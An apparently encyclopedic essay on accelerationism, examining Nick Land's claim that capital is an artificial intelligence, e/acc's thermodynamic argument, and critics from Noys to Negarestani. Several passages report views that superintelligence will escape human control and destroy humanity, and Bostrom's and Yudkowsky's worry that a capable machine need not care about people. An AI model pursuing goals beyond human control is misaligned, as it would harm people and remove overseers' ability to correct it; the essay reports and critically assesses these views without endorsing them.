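# Would economic competition produce superintelligence? The accelerationist case and its critics

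## What is claimed, and by whom

Accelerationism is a family of views which hold that capitalism and technology drive each other forward, and that people should intensify this process instead of restraining it. Many accelerationists also expect economic competition to produce superintelligence, meaning a single or collective intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Some of them think this would be the best thing that could happen to civilization. The British philosopher Nick Land, the most influential accelerationist, expects superintelligence to destroy humanity and welcomes it anyway.

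The prediction depends on positive feedback, a loop in which a process's output strengthens the process that made it. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or two the loudspeaker is howling. A thermostat uses negative feedback, cutting the heating when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays about the same. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) bases its definition of accelerationism on this contrast. It uses thermostats and steam-engine governors as models for whatever holds a society in place, and describes capitalism as positive feedback, a circuit in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other.

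But the howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches its maximum power. So finding a positive feedback loop in the economy shows that something will grow for a while, but not how fast or how far.

An intelligence explosion is the same kind of loop inside AI research. AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, and machine intelligence escalates rapidly. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Accelerationists use the term "technocapital singularity" for the point at which markets and machines improve each other beyond human control. That loop depends on profits, which pay for better machines that earn further profits. An intelligence explosion needs only research that feeds on itself, so it could in principle happen in a government laboratory that never sells anything.

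### Four separate claims

Both admirers and opponents of accelerationism tend to run four claims together.

1. The economy already is a superintelligence. Markets and firms, taken as a whole, out-think any human being.
2. Competition will build a superintelligence, whatever any one person, company or government decides.
3. A single city, technology hub or firm could take off ahead of everyone else, improving so fast that the rest of the world could not catch up.
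4. The result would be good.

Any one of these four claims could be true while the other three are false. For example, prices may combine more knowledge than any planner could hold, and that may be enough to make the world economy a superintelligence today. Even then, AI research could stall next year, no region would ever have to pull away from the others, and the superintelligence might serve people badly.

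Even if the economy is not a mind of any kind, competition between firms could produce a superintelligence by trial and error, just as natural selection produced brains. Rivals could copy each other's advances so quickly that none gets far ahead, and the results could be dreadful.

A take-off in one place does not require competition. A government with no serious rival could gather its best researchers in a closed laboratory for reasons of prestige, and the take-off could happen there. Someone can also think that superintelligence would be good if it were built, while doubting that anyone will build it.

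The claims bear on each other as evidence. If one firm could take off alone, every other firm has more reason to race, which makes competition more likely to produce superintelligence. The same possibility weakens one of the main arguments for a good outcome. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, mostly expect AI to behave well because many AI systems will compete in the market and keep one another in check. If one firm took off alone, its AI would no longer face that check.

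### From Marx to Warwick

The oldest part of the accelerationist case is Karl Marx's account of capital. In *Capital* (1867), he described it as money invested in production to make more money, which is then reinvested. Owners who stop reinvesting lose to those who continue, so they expand more to survive than out of greed. Accelerationists also like to quote an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution.

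They also draw on his notebooks of 1857–58, the *Grundrisse*. Marx wrote there of a "general intellect", the shared stock of science and know-how on which wealth would come to depend as machines took over manual work. He expected this to undermine capitalism, since in his theory profit comes from wage labor. The Mexican newspaper Crónica, in *El capitalismo... ¿cobró conciencia y usa la IA* (2026), explains Land's position as an inversion of that passage, with the general intellect passing from humanity to capital.

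The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari popularized the slogan "accelerate the process", a phrase they borrowed from Nietzsche. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) they asked whether revolutionaries should pull their countries out of the world market or push the market's own movement further, and they leaned toward pushing. They called this movement deterritorialization, the loosening of things from fixed places and customary uses, as when land that a village held by tradition becomes an asset anyone can buy. They thought capitalism also ties things down again, in new ways. Nick Land kept the idea of loosening but dropped the idea of tying down. The omission matters because if markets regularly generate their own brakes, such as monopolies, the feedback loop contains a mechanism that regulates it.

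Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group of students, artists and theorists that included Sadie Plant and Mark Fisher. They read Deleuze and Guattari alongside cyberpunk novels and cybernetics, the science of feedback and control. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker profile that the site Kritik Bakış reposted, opens with "Meltdown", a talk Land gave at a Warwick conference in spring 1994. In it, he announced that a "technocapital singularity" was capturing the Earth. Admirers still repeat the talk's line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future" to him.

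Few people in the room understood Nick Land. By 1998 he had had a breakdown and left academia. He resurfaced in Shanghai in the early 2000s, and in 2012 he attacked democracy as a drag on growth in a long online essay on the "Dark Enlightenment", which gave a movement of far-right bloggers its name. According to *Per salvare l'Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza*, an article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, he contrasted the decaying centers of American cities with Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong and Singapore, whose density he saw as tending toward the technocapital singularity. This is an early form of the idea that one place might reach the singularity first.

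### Left, right and effective

None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. The critic Benjamin Noys gave the tendency that name as a reproach. The New Yorker profile dates the coinage to 2008, while *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, places it in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. The theorist Alex Williams wrote in e-flux in 2013 that Noys was criticizing Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard, all French writers of the 1970s. Noys's passage on them, which the online archive Monoskop reproduces, begins with Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys thought the accelerationists wanted to crash through this barrier by making capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better".

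The first people to adopt the label with pride were on the left. Williams and Nick Srnicek published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They agreed with Land that competition between capitalists sets technological development in motion, but called his belief that capitalist speed alone could bring about a singularity "myopic". They thought that by 2013 capitalism was holding technology back, with companies fighting over patents and releasing slightly better gadgets while people worked as hard as ever. They proposed taking over the infrastructure that capitalism had built and using it for common ends through planning. They cited Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to run an economy with the help of computers, as an example of the right spirit, though they conceded that it had failed.

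Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was artificial, and that anything that consistently feeds acceleration must in essence be capital. This makes his claim true by definition. If a planned economy ever out-invented the market economies, he would have to call it capital too, which leaves open whether planning could do it. By 2017 he observed that left accelerationism had largely returned to ordinary socialist politics. He saw the energy passing to younger writers who called themselves "unconditional" accelerationists, of neither left nor right.

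Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began separately. Its earliest known text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that one of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause human extinction. Verdon and his allies want the fastest possible technological progress, especially in AI, and they trust markets to steer it. They support this with an argument from thermodynamics. Unlike Land, who expects nothing human to survive, they expect intelligence and consciousness to spread through the universe in human or machine form.

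The movement became widely known in 2023, when prominent investors added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. One of them, Marc Andreessen, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. It celebrates a "techno-capital" spiral and lists Land among its "patron saints".

Far-right terrorists who want to destroy society and build a white ethnostate also use the word "accelerationism", but they are a different group from the accelerationists who look to technology, as the philosopher Vincent Lê makes clear in *The No-Human Future* (2026).

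### The return of Nick Land

Interest in Land rose sharply in 2025. That spring Elon Musk wrote that humanity looked more and more like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. In The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025), Mark O'Connell discussed the remark alongside Land's ideas and their influence in Silicon Valley, but still called Land a niche figure. In October Tucker Carlson, one of the most popular podcasters in the United States, spent nearly half an hour discussing Land with a guest, Conrad Flynn, who said that in Land's view people are using AI to build the demons of the Book of Revelation. Long articles on Land appeared in *Compact*, *Tablet* and the *Financial Times* at about the same time, according to Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land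 November*.

The New Yorker profile followed early in 2026. It describes a party for Land in a San Francisco mansion, where young employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney gathered round a fire pit to ask him what would happen next. *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026) reports that a crowd turned up at a Baptist church in Melbourne in May for the launch of Lê's book about Land.

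It is harder to say how much Land has influenced anyone who builds AI. Andreessen has publicly praised him, and people in Silicon Valley told the New Yorker about reading groups. This is evidence that he has an audience, but it is far from evidence that any company did something because of him. Land says the influence runs the other way. In an interview quoted in The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he rejected the idea that a wild thought of his had passed into Silicon Valley and become influential there: "That stuff is coming back to us."

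In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) judged that the movement he had named was more or less dead, especially on the left, though its right wing had lasted. He now defined accelerationism as a movement that embraces technology to break through to a *post*-capitalist future. This definition fits Srnicek and Williams well but hardly fits e/acc at all. It also fits Land badly, because he recognizes no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it.

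### The critics

The critics are also divided. Some economists doubt that technological progress will run away. They can accept that technology helps produce more technology, but they doubt that each round of progress is bigger than the last, because new ideas may get harder to find and slow parts of the economy can hold back the fast ones. William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for work on climate and growth, has looked in economic data for signs of an approaching singularity and found most of them missing.

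Others accept that machine intelligence may grow explosively but doubt that it will do so in one place. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, who thought a single AI project might overtake the whole world. Hanson thought that useful innovations are numerous and mostly small, that they leak to others, and that innovators depend on trade with everyone else, so the world economy would speed up more or less together.

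Left-wing critics tend to dispute the claim that the outcome is inevitable. The *Spike* column grants Land that capital is a vast force beyond any individual's control, but denies that the outcome is settled. It attributes the present state of affairs to failures of policy and regulation, which people could have handled differently.

Others think the process is real and dangerous, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a general readership. Both defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people at all. They agree with Land more than the e/acc optimists do about what is likely to happen to human beings if nobody intervenes, but unlike him, they want to stop it.

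## Nick Land's argument that capital is an artificial intelligence

Nick Land goes further than most people who expect competition to produce superintelligence, because he thinks capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. He said so in a filmed interview, according to *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), a Lithuanian study of his idea of capital. If he is right, today's AI companies are completing a machine that merchants and navigators began to assemble around 1500.

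The idea began in philosophy, before it had much to do with computers. Kant held that people know the world only as their minds present it, never as it is in itself. Land called this unknowable reality the Outside, and he placed in it a blind, impersonal desire that he took from Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Georges Bataille. In 1988 he was still hostile to capital and encouraged a feminist revolt against it. By the early 1990s he had taken up Deleuze and Guattari and was describing capital as something alien that works through people from the Outside. Tuomas notes that Land counted Deleuze and Guattari among the great cyberneticists, even though they had warned that their "machines" were not ordinary technical or cybernetic ones. Much of this philosophy survives in the style of Land's essays, which often read like horror fiction, but his underlying argument does not depend on it.

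### The argument in five steps

Land never wrote the argument out in order, but readers can put it together from three texts: the 1994 talk *Meltdown*; "Teleoplexy", a set of short numbered notes in Mackay and Avanessian's 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing, *#ACCELERATE#*; and Land's 2017 introduction.

1. Prices turn the economy into a kind of computation. Money puts an hour of nursing and a ton of steel on the same numerical scale, and buyers and sellers react to the numbers.
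2. Owners put profit back into better means of making profit.
3. Competition favors whatever raises productivity and the value of assets. Over time, this means more complex, better connected and more intelligent machinery.
4. The process therefore stops serving the purposes of the people in it. It grows in order to grow.
5. The history of capital is thus the assembly of a machine intelligence, which is complete once the price system channels investment into its own self-improvement.

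The claim about prices is close to ordinary economics, since Friedrich Hayek had already described prices as a way of pooling knowledge that no single person has. For the claim about reinvestment, Land relies on another Austrian economist, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, and his idea of "roundabout" production. Someone who catches fish by hand can instead go hungry for a week to weave a net, then eat much better afterwards. Weaving the net is both saving and toolmaking, which is why Land thinks technology and economics are barely separable and calls their joint process "techonomic".

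Land's best argument that the process escapes human purposes concerns wages. Labor is a cost, so a company saves money by using a machine that does the same work for less, whatever anyone there feels about machines. When every company does this, the economy steadily removes people from production, though nobody intended it. For this reason, he calls man a "drag" on capital in "Meltdown". The rich are no exception, because they can profit from the system only by following its rule of maximizing profit.

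Most economists could accept much of this argument. The last two steps, in which Land goes from saying that nobody is in charge of the economy to saying that the economy is turning into a mind, are harder to accept.

### Teleoplexy, and how the future acts on the present

Land invented the word "teleoplexy" for purpose that has become tangled with itself (*telos* is Greek for an end or goal). A tool normally gets its purpose from the person using it. Land thinks capital began as a tool for satisfying human wants and became a process in which people make tools to make more tools. He compares this to what biologists call teleonomy, apparent purpose that nobody intended, as when people say an eye is "for" seeing.

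He also treats teleoplexy as a quantity like temperature. It can be higher or lower, but it does not add up, just as combining two cups of water at 50 degrees does not make water at 100 degrees. He calls it "indistinguishable from intelligence" and says that accelerationists must eventually measure it. He suggests that productivity, competitiveness and asset prices express it, but offers no unit or method for measuring it. Later in "Teleoplexy" he concedes that different measures of capital and of "cybernetic intensity" may not agree with one another. This concession damages his argument, because if asset values can rise while intelligence does not, the growth of capital is not evidence that a mind is forming.

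The strangest part of Land's theory is that the future acts on the past. In "Meltdown" he describes modern history as camouflage for an "invasion from the future", and he seems to mean it. "Teleoplexy" contains a more sober version. The price of an asset depends on what investors think it will earn:

value today = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here E₁ is the earnings expected one year from now, E₂ the earnings expected two years from now, and r the yearly return that investors demand. At 10 percent, a factory expected to earn $110 million next year and nothing afterwards is worth $100 million now. If investors come to believe that machine intelligence will be enormously profitable, shares in AI companies rise at once. The companies can then raise money, hire researchers and build the technology that investors imagined. In this sense, a technology that does not exist yet can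 direct the work of thousands of people.

This is true and important, but investors act on their present beliefs about the future, and those beliefs can be false. During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, they invested heavily in many companies that never became profitable.

Land's circle at Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself real. The theorist Patricia Reed, writing in the same anthology as Land, drew a conclusion from this idea that he would not like. She cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of how traders adopted a famous formula for pricing options, and asks what sort of future people want to bring about this way. If expectations steer investment, anyone who can change expectations can redirect it, including a government that announces a credible ban.

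### Capital in the notation of machine learning

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), two researchers at ETH Zurich, tried to make the idea precise in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* by restating it in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program, or agent, observes something, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the result. Its history is the record of everything it has observed and done. Formally, an agent is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next observation.

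Their model consists of ten propositions. Capital comes in indivisible units, like cents. Each unit gives whoever controls it something to observe and something to do, much as a share in a company comes with news about the company and the option of selling. The number of observations and actions therefore grows in proportion to the amount of capital. Some actions generate new units, which open up further observations and actions. Accumulated capital at time t is the sum of all rewards so far:

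Gₜ = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

People, companies and nations each control a bundle of units, and the model assumes that each of them aims to enlarge its bundle. One way to express this goal is as a sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience. A dollar ten steps away counts for about 35 cents today at γ = 0.9 and about a tenth of a cent at γ = 0.5.

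Carissimo and Korecki also consider a changing world, where a natural disaster or a new invention can alter what there is to observe and do, and where some actions are irreversible. Agents in this world can still pursue more capital, but they can't be sure of ever reaching the maximum, because it keeps changing. Carissimo and Korecki therefore conclude that "maximizing capital" is not well defined.

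The two researchers consider capital artificially intelligent to the extent that calculation drives its decisions. They count all calculation as optimization, and by AI they mean deep learning systems that engineers train by optimization. Some agents, such as trading algorithms, choose their actions by calculation, but a person may refuse a profitable deal on ethical grounds, which the researchers think no calculation can capture. One of their examples of calculation is a recommendation algorithm, which uses data about users to make suggestions that keep them watching and so bring in advertising money.

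This improves in one way on Land's claim that capital is an artificial intelligence, because it makes the claim a matter of degree that someone could try to estimate. But it measures how agents reach their decisions, not how good those decisions are. A bank that replaced its best loan officers with a crude credit formula would become more "artificially intelligent" by this standard while making worse loans.

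The model's assumptions also include most of what a reader might hope it would prove. The pursuit of accumulation is one of the ten propositions. Rewards are natural-number multiples of the smallest unit, so they are never negative, which means that nobody can lose money and accumulated capital can never fall. Allowing negative rewards would easily fix this, but the propositions would then not determine whether accumulated capital grows or shrinks.

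The model also has no variable for skill, so it does not predict that intelligence will rise. A savings account that automatically reinvests its interest has units, generates more of them and accumulates indefinitely, but it never learns anything. Carissimo and Korecki leave testing the model against economic crises and large transfers of wealth to future work. Very much unlike Land, they conclude that optimization has no intentions of its own and that people should look for meaning outside capital.

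### One agent or many?

A system can optimize a quantity without being an agent. A soap film, for example, settles into the shape with the smallest area, but nobody thinks it is trying to do anything. One reasonable test of agency is whether a system finds another way to the same end when something blocks the first. Companies often pass this test. If a government bans a company's main product, the company will usually try to sell a different one.

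It is much less clear that capital as a whole passes. Money flows around a ban because many people are each looking after themselves, and none of them needs to care about the total. In his work on bitcoin, quoted in 421's *Nick Land*, Land wrote that "Capital is essentially capitals, at war". "Meltdown" also describes each part of the system encouraging people to spend as much as possible, while the system as a whole needs them to hold back.

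The formal model makes this problem worse for Land. Carissimo and Korecki equate an agent's agency with the amount of capital it controls, so an economy with a few huge owners contains stronger agents than one with millions of small ones. By that measure, capital would be most like a single mind under a world monopoly and least like one under the fierce competition that Land celebrates. The model's joint probability distribution over all units of capital does not make them one thing, since even unrelated variables have a joint distribution.

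Land's best reply is that these objections don't matter, because natural selection produced brains even though it is not an agent and the organisms it acts on also compete with each other. The reply works, but it undermines his most famous claim, that capital is an artificial intelligence. By the same reasoning, capitalism could build a superintelligence without ever having been an intelligence itself.

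### Growth, speed and intelligence

A bacterial colony expands very effectively without getting any smarter. Capital can also expand this way, for instance when its owners buy land, lobby for subsidies or collect rent from a monopoly. Land's conclusion follows only if investment in intelligence pays better than these alternatives, often enough and for long enough.

The strongest part of Land's case that economic competition would produce superintelligence is his argument about wages. Every industry pays people to think, so a machine that thinks more cheaply would have customers everywhere. But if most jobs need only ordinary competence, a machine far beyond that level might earn little more than one that is just good enough.

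Harder work is also easily mistaken for smarter machines. In *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2014) recalls the car factories of Detroit, where robot production lines were displacing workers. Radical black workers in the 1970s said that much of this so-called automation was an old-fashioned speed-up of the line under unsafe conditions. Land's claim in "Meltdown" that capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped offers an answer. The claim fairly describes some industries, but it leaves his argument to be proved later.

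Alex Williams attacked the idea of acceleration itself. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, argues that Land confuses acceleration with speed. Capitalism may move very fast, but always within the same fixed rules, of which the most important is accumulation for its own sake. Real acceleration would change the direction of travel as well. Reed compares the situation to a fairground ride that spins its passengers until they feel sick and leaves them where they started. (Strictly speaking, those passengers are accelerating the whole time, toward the center, but her meaning is clear enough.)

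Williams supported this by arguing that the great age of technological ambition had ended in about 1979. He thought the Soviet and American space programs had collapsed for lack of political support and that only gadgets were left, a complaint he also made in his manifesto with Srnicek. Land had already dismissed crewed spaceflight as a "stunt". On the matter of gadgets, events have favored Land. Within a decade of Williams's essay, private companies had released large language models, and what capitalist firms are now building is more than marginally improved consumer gadgetry.

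The conceptual objection remains, but Land has a good answer to it too. A fixed criterion of success is compatible with endless novelty. Evolution has always followed one rule, that whatever leaves more surviving offspring spreads, and it has still produced organisms as different as moss and humans. Williams can reply that capital will only ever produce profitable novelty, but this objection is about the direction of the process and leaves open how far it can go.

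Williams also reports a more technical objection by the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani. Computers work in separate steps and round off numbers, while nature is continuous, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error can grow until the forecast is worthless. A loop of pure computation would therefore stop tracking the world accurately. But a firm can win with imperfect forecasts if they are better than its rivals'. Real capital also includes factories, ships and people, which continually provide new measurements of the world.

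A feedback loop can also exhaust what sustains it. Tuomas cites the threat of climate change against Land's confidence that the process leads to a singularity. Land partly agrees, since he says in "Teleoplexy" that explosions can last only in extremely unusual cases and predicts that modern societies will spend most of their effort on controlling one.

### What would count against the theory

Land once dated the approach to the singularity. "Meltdown" lists its thresholds as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to 1, so they can never add up to more than 512 years, and the series never passes 2012. This regularity suggests that Land chose the dates to fit the arithmetic. He says that they follow a logistic curve, but a logistic curve eventually levels off, while these thresholds keep getting closer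 together.

Land's prediction for 2012 did not come true. Noys anticipates the defense that it was a hyperstition and that Land does not believe in ordinary linear time. But if nobody can hold Land to the prediction, it isn't worth much. Land did better on the technology. In the same text, he contrasted plodding expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write, with "connectionist" AI, which he called explosive. Connectionist AI means neural networks, the kind of system that leads the field today.

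By 2014 Land was more careful. In "Teleoplexy" he says that accelerationists must track whether events "confirm or disconfirm" the expectation of a singularity, and he admits that someone might abort it, perhaps in the name of friendly AI. But two of his other claims make the theory hard to disprove. He thinks large institutions such as states, companies and cities will probably hide the advance toward singularity, so a lack of visible progress would not count against his theory. He also defines capital as whatever feeds acceleration, so he can credit any breakthrough to capital, including one from a government laboratory.

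Noys finds the same habit in Land's politics, which he once named "Deleuzian Thatcherism". When capitalism disappoints, its admirers can always say that the state never fully freed it. Politicians said this after the financial crash of 2008, and Land makes a more extreme version of the argument. In the 1990s he drew on the historian Fernand Braudel, who had distinguished markets from capitalism, which he considered a monopolistic "anti-market". But Braudel liked markets because they were local, face-to-face and controllable, while Land admires them as vast forces beyond anyone's control. Noys points out that the country Land turned to as the most capitalist of all was China, where the state directed much of the development. A Landian could answer with a claim that can at least be checked, that China grew fastest where it loosened control, in its special economic zones.

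In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, on the philosophy blog The Dangerous Maybe, another critic of Land suggests that the statement "capitalism is artificial intelligence" belongs to a category Kant thought was empty, truths by definition that only experience can reveal. The idea of capitalism does not contain the idea of AI, so the statement is not true by definition in the way "all bachelors are unmarried" is. Nor is it an ordinary factual claim, because Land asserts it as an identity that could not be otherwise. On this reading, if capitalism one day produces a superintelligence, people will see that it was one all along.

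But they would not see that, because capitalism could produce an AI without having been one itself, just as a quarry can supply the stone for a cathedral without being a cathedral. A commenter on the blog made a more modest claim, that tendencies in and around capitalism push toward something like AI, and that whatever emerges will change capitalism too.

Evidence can count for or against that version. It would be less plausible if more capable machines earned poor returns for decades and investors moved their money from AI to property. It would also be less plausible if a government without serious rivals built the first superintelligence, or if an international limit on AI held for a long time while markets for everything else flourished.

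### Selection and justification

Negarestani attacked Land again in December 2025 in a deliberately rude lecture, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025). He accuses Land of replacing reasons with selection. In his account, Land treats whatever wins as intelligent and whatever survives as deserving to survive, and diagnoses objections as the panic of a species that is about to lose. Nobody can argue against this position, because Land treats every objection as a symptom of that panic.

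His sharpest point is that a trait can be selected without being selected *for*. Evolution selected hearts for pumping blood, and the thumping noise came along with it. Similarly, successful companies may have clever software, but they may also have cheap credit and friends in government. Land's argument requires the market to select for intelligence, but we can't tell from the companies' survival which of these traits it was selecting for.

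Landians can sometimes show that greater intelligence gives a firm a competitive advantage. If two firms sell the same product and differ only in how well they forecast demand, the better forecaster wastes less stock and can undercut the other. Economists can look for similar cases, so the objection leaves Land's followers with research to do, and some of it may support them.

Negarestani makes a similar point about prices, which Land treats as the measure of what is valuable. He argues that a price is a signal, not a reason, and that it also reflects who had power, what was scarce and who had no choice. He also rejects Land's claim that means have become ends. Land once argued that if pursuing anything we want leads through a machine he called Pythia, then what we really want is Pythia. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that what he really wants is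 oxygen.

He also borrows from Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who developed a general theory of organization. Bogdanov thought that selection depends on the environment and that people can rebuild it. Applied to markets, this means laws on property, monopoly and liability help determine which companies win, and legislatures can rewrite those laws. Land would answer that countries also compete, and that capital will leave the ones with inconvenient rules.

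Vincent Lê makes the most serious defense of Land in a 2019 essay that Negarestani discusses. Lê thinks rationalists like Negarestani are dogmatic humanists because they insist that any intelligence must answer to human practices of giving reasons. He argues that a superior intelligence might expose our favorite ideas as illusions far more effectively than debate could, and that "only time will tell". Negarestani replies that Lê is himself giving a reason, even though he claims to have outgrown them.

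Land and Negarestani are arguing about different things. We can find out whether superintelligence arrives by waiting, and little in Negarestani's lecture shows that it will not. He accepts that feedback loops can amplify and accelerate, but denies that this would make the outcome right, or even an improvement. Waiting cannot settle that question, especially if Land is correct that no humans will be around to judge the result.

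## The physics argument of effective accelerationism

The founders of effective accelerationism wanted to reach a conclusion similar to Nick Land's, but from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, rather than from philosophy. They set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points by Guillaume Verdon and a co-author known only as Bayeslord.

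They start with matter that has a steady supply of energy, like the surface of the Earth under the sun. Such matter, they write, rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and convert it into entropy (roughly a measure of disorder, which waste heat increases). They take this idea, "dissipative adaptation", from the physicist Jeremy England, and say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it. Life is one example, since living things capture energy and their copies capture more. Evolution therefore favors whatever copies itself well. Intelligence improves energy capture faster than evolution does, because it lets an organism find resources by spotting patterns within its own lifetime.

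Verdon and Bayeslord then turn to companies and states, which they regard as large organisms made of people. They argue that these compete under capitalism and that resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, as Land had said. In their view, the process tends toward the technocapital singularity, and people should speed it up because this follows the "will of the universe".

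A biologist could accept much of this. The claim that the universe favors the outcome is different because it is about probabilities, and the physics behind it is exact enough to check.

### Crooks's relation

A film of a cup smashing on the floor looks absurd when someone plays it backwards. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks put a number on the absurdity. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature,

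P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that the system, starting at the beginning, follows a particular path. P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards if it starts at the end and any outside force also runs in reverse. ΔS is the entropy produced on the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy. (For one exact arrangement of atoms turning into another, ΔS is the entropy added to the surroundings. For broader changes, such as one bacterium becoming two, physicists also count the change inside the system and average over the possible paths.)

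If a path produces 10 units of entropy, it is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as its reverse. At 20 units, the ratio is about 485 million. The ratio grows exponentially with the entropy produced, and everyday processes produce far more than 20 units. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (Marsland and England, 2017) cites an estimate of the probability that two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and its food within twenty minutes. It is about e^(−100,000,000,000), or one in a number with 43 billion digits.

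But the relation only compares a path with its own reverse. Imagine a system in state A that can reach either B or C within an hour:

| Change | Entropy produced | Chance of going | Chance of coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| A to C | 2 units | 1 in 2 | 1 in 15 |

Both rows obey Crooks's relation, but the system is 500 times as likely to end up in C, which produces a fifth as much entropy. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point about England's theory and credits it to an anonymous referee.

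The relation also cannot be used to predict how soon anything will happen. A sheet of paper would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can lie in a drawer for centuries. Nor does the relation depend on what kind of thing produces the entropy. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon pointed out that people are much better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. That is true, but per kilogram, burning wood gives off heat thousands of times as fast as a person does. Extinction is irreversible too, so Crooks's relation applies to the death of a species as much as to its spread.

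### What Jeremy England claimed

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) derives the minimum heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. The minimum is higher when the copy is more orderly, is made faster, or lasts longer before falling apart. England found that the gut bacterium *E. coli*, when dividing every twenty minutes, gives off less than three times the minimum, which he considered remarkably efficient.

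He also compared RNA and DNA, two molecules that carry genetic information. One chemical reaction that joins up RNA releases about 10 kilocalories per mole. An RNA molecule that doubles every hour must give off at least 7, so it can run on this reaction. DNA lasts so much longer that it would have to give off 16, so it can't copy itself that fast by the same means. In this case, physics rules out the copier that would have to produce more entropy. Copying requires giving off heat, and it would be odd to treat that heat as the goal.

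Dissipative adaptation came next. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, went beyond Crooks by comparing two different outcomes, X and Y, from the same starting point. Simplified a little, their result is

ln [P(X)/P(Y)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for X minus the value for Y. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the probability of going back to the start, which is high when there are few barriers in either direction. Ψ is the average heat given off while the outcome forms, and Φ grows as that heat becomes less predictable. If Ω, R and Φ are the same for both outcomes, the one that gave off more heat is exponentially more likely, and e/acc relies on this part of the equation.

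In a simple model, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows, with walls of equal height on either side. An outside force shakes the left-hand hollow and its wall up and down together, and the particle tends to hop left when the wall is low, giving off heat as it drops. If the walls are normally 20 times as high as the typical energy of thermal motion, and the hop gives off 10 times that energy as heat, then at the best moment a hop to the left is 22,000 times as likely as a hop to the right. But to hold R steady, Perunov and colleagues had to arrange the shaking so that returning to the middle was equally hard from both sides, which they call a contrivance. Outside such a model, R can change, and its effect can easily outweigh that of the heat.

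They acknowledge that calculating R for a complicated system takes as much knowledge as simulating the whole system, and that the averages can depend on paths so rare that nobody would ever see them. They describe the step from simple models to matter in general as a plausibility argument, and offer some support for it. In a simulation, a mixture of toy chemicals came to vibrate in tune with the force driving it, and in another group's experiment, silver nanorods assembled themselves to match the color of the light shining on them.

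Their theory also concerns the heat a structure gives off while it forms, and it need not keep giving off heat afterwards. In a 2015 article, England warned that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Marsh describes a later simulation by England and two colleagues in which the chemicals absorbed a lot of energy before reaching states in which they absorbed less. None of this work predicts that matter will become intelligent. England does not seem to have commented publicly on e/acc.

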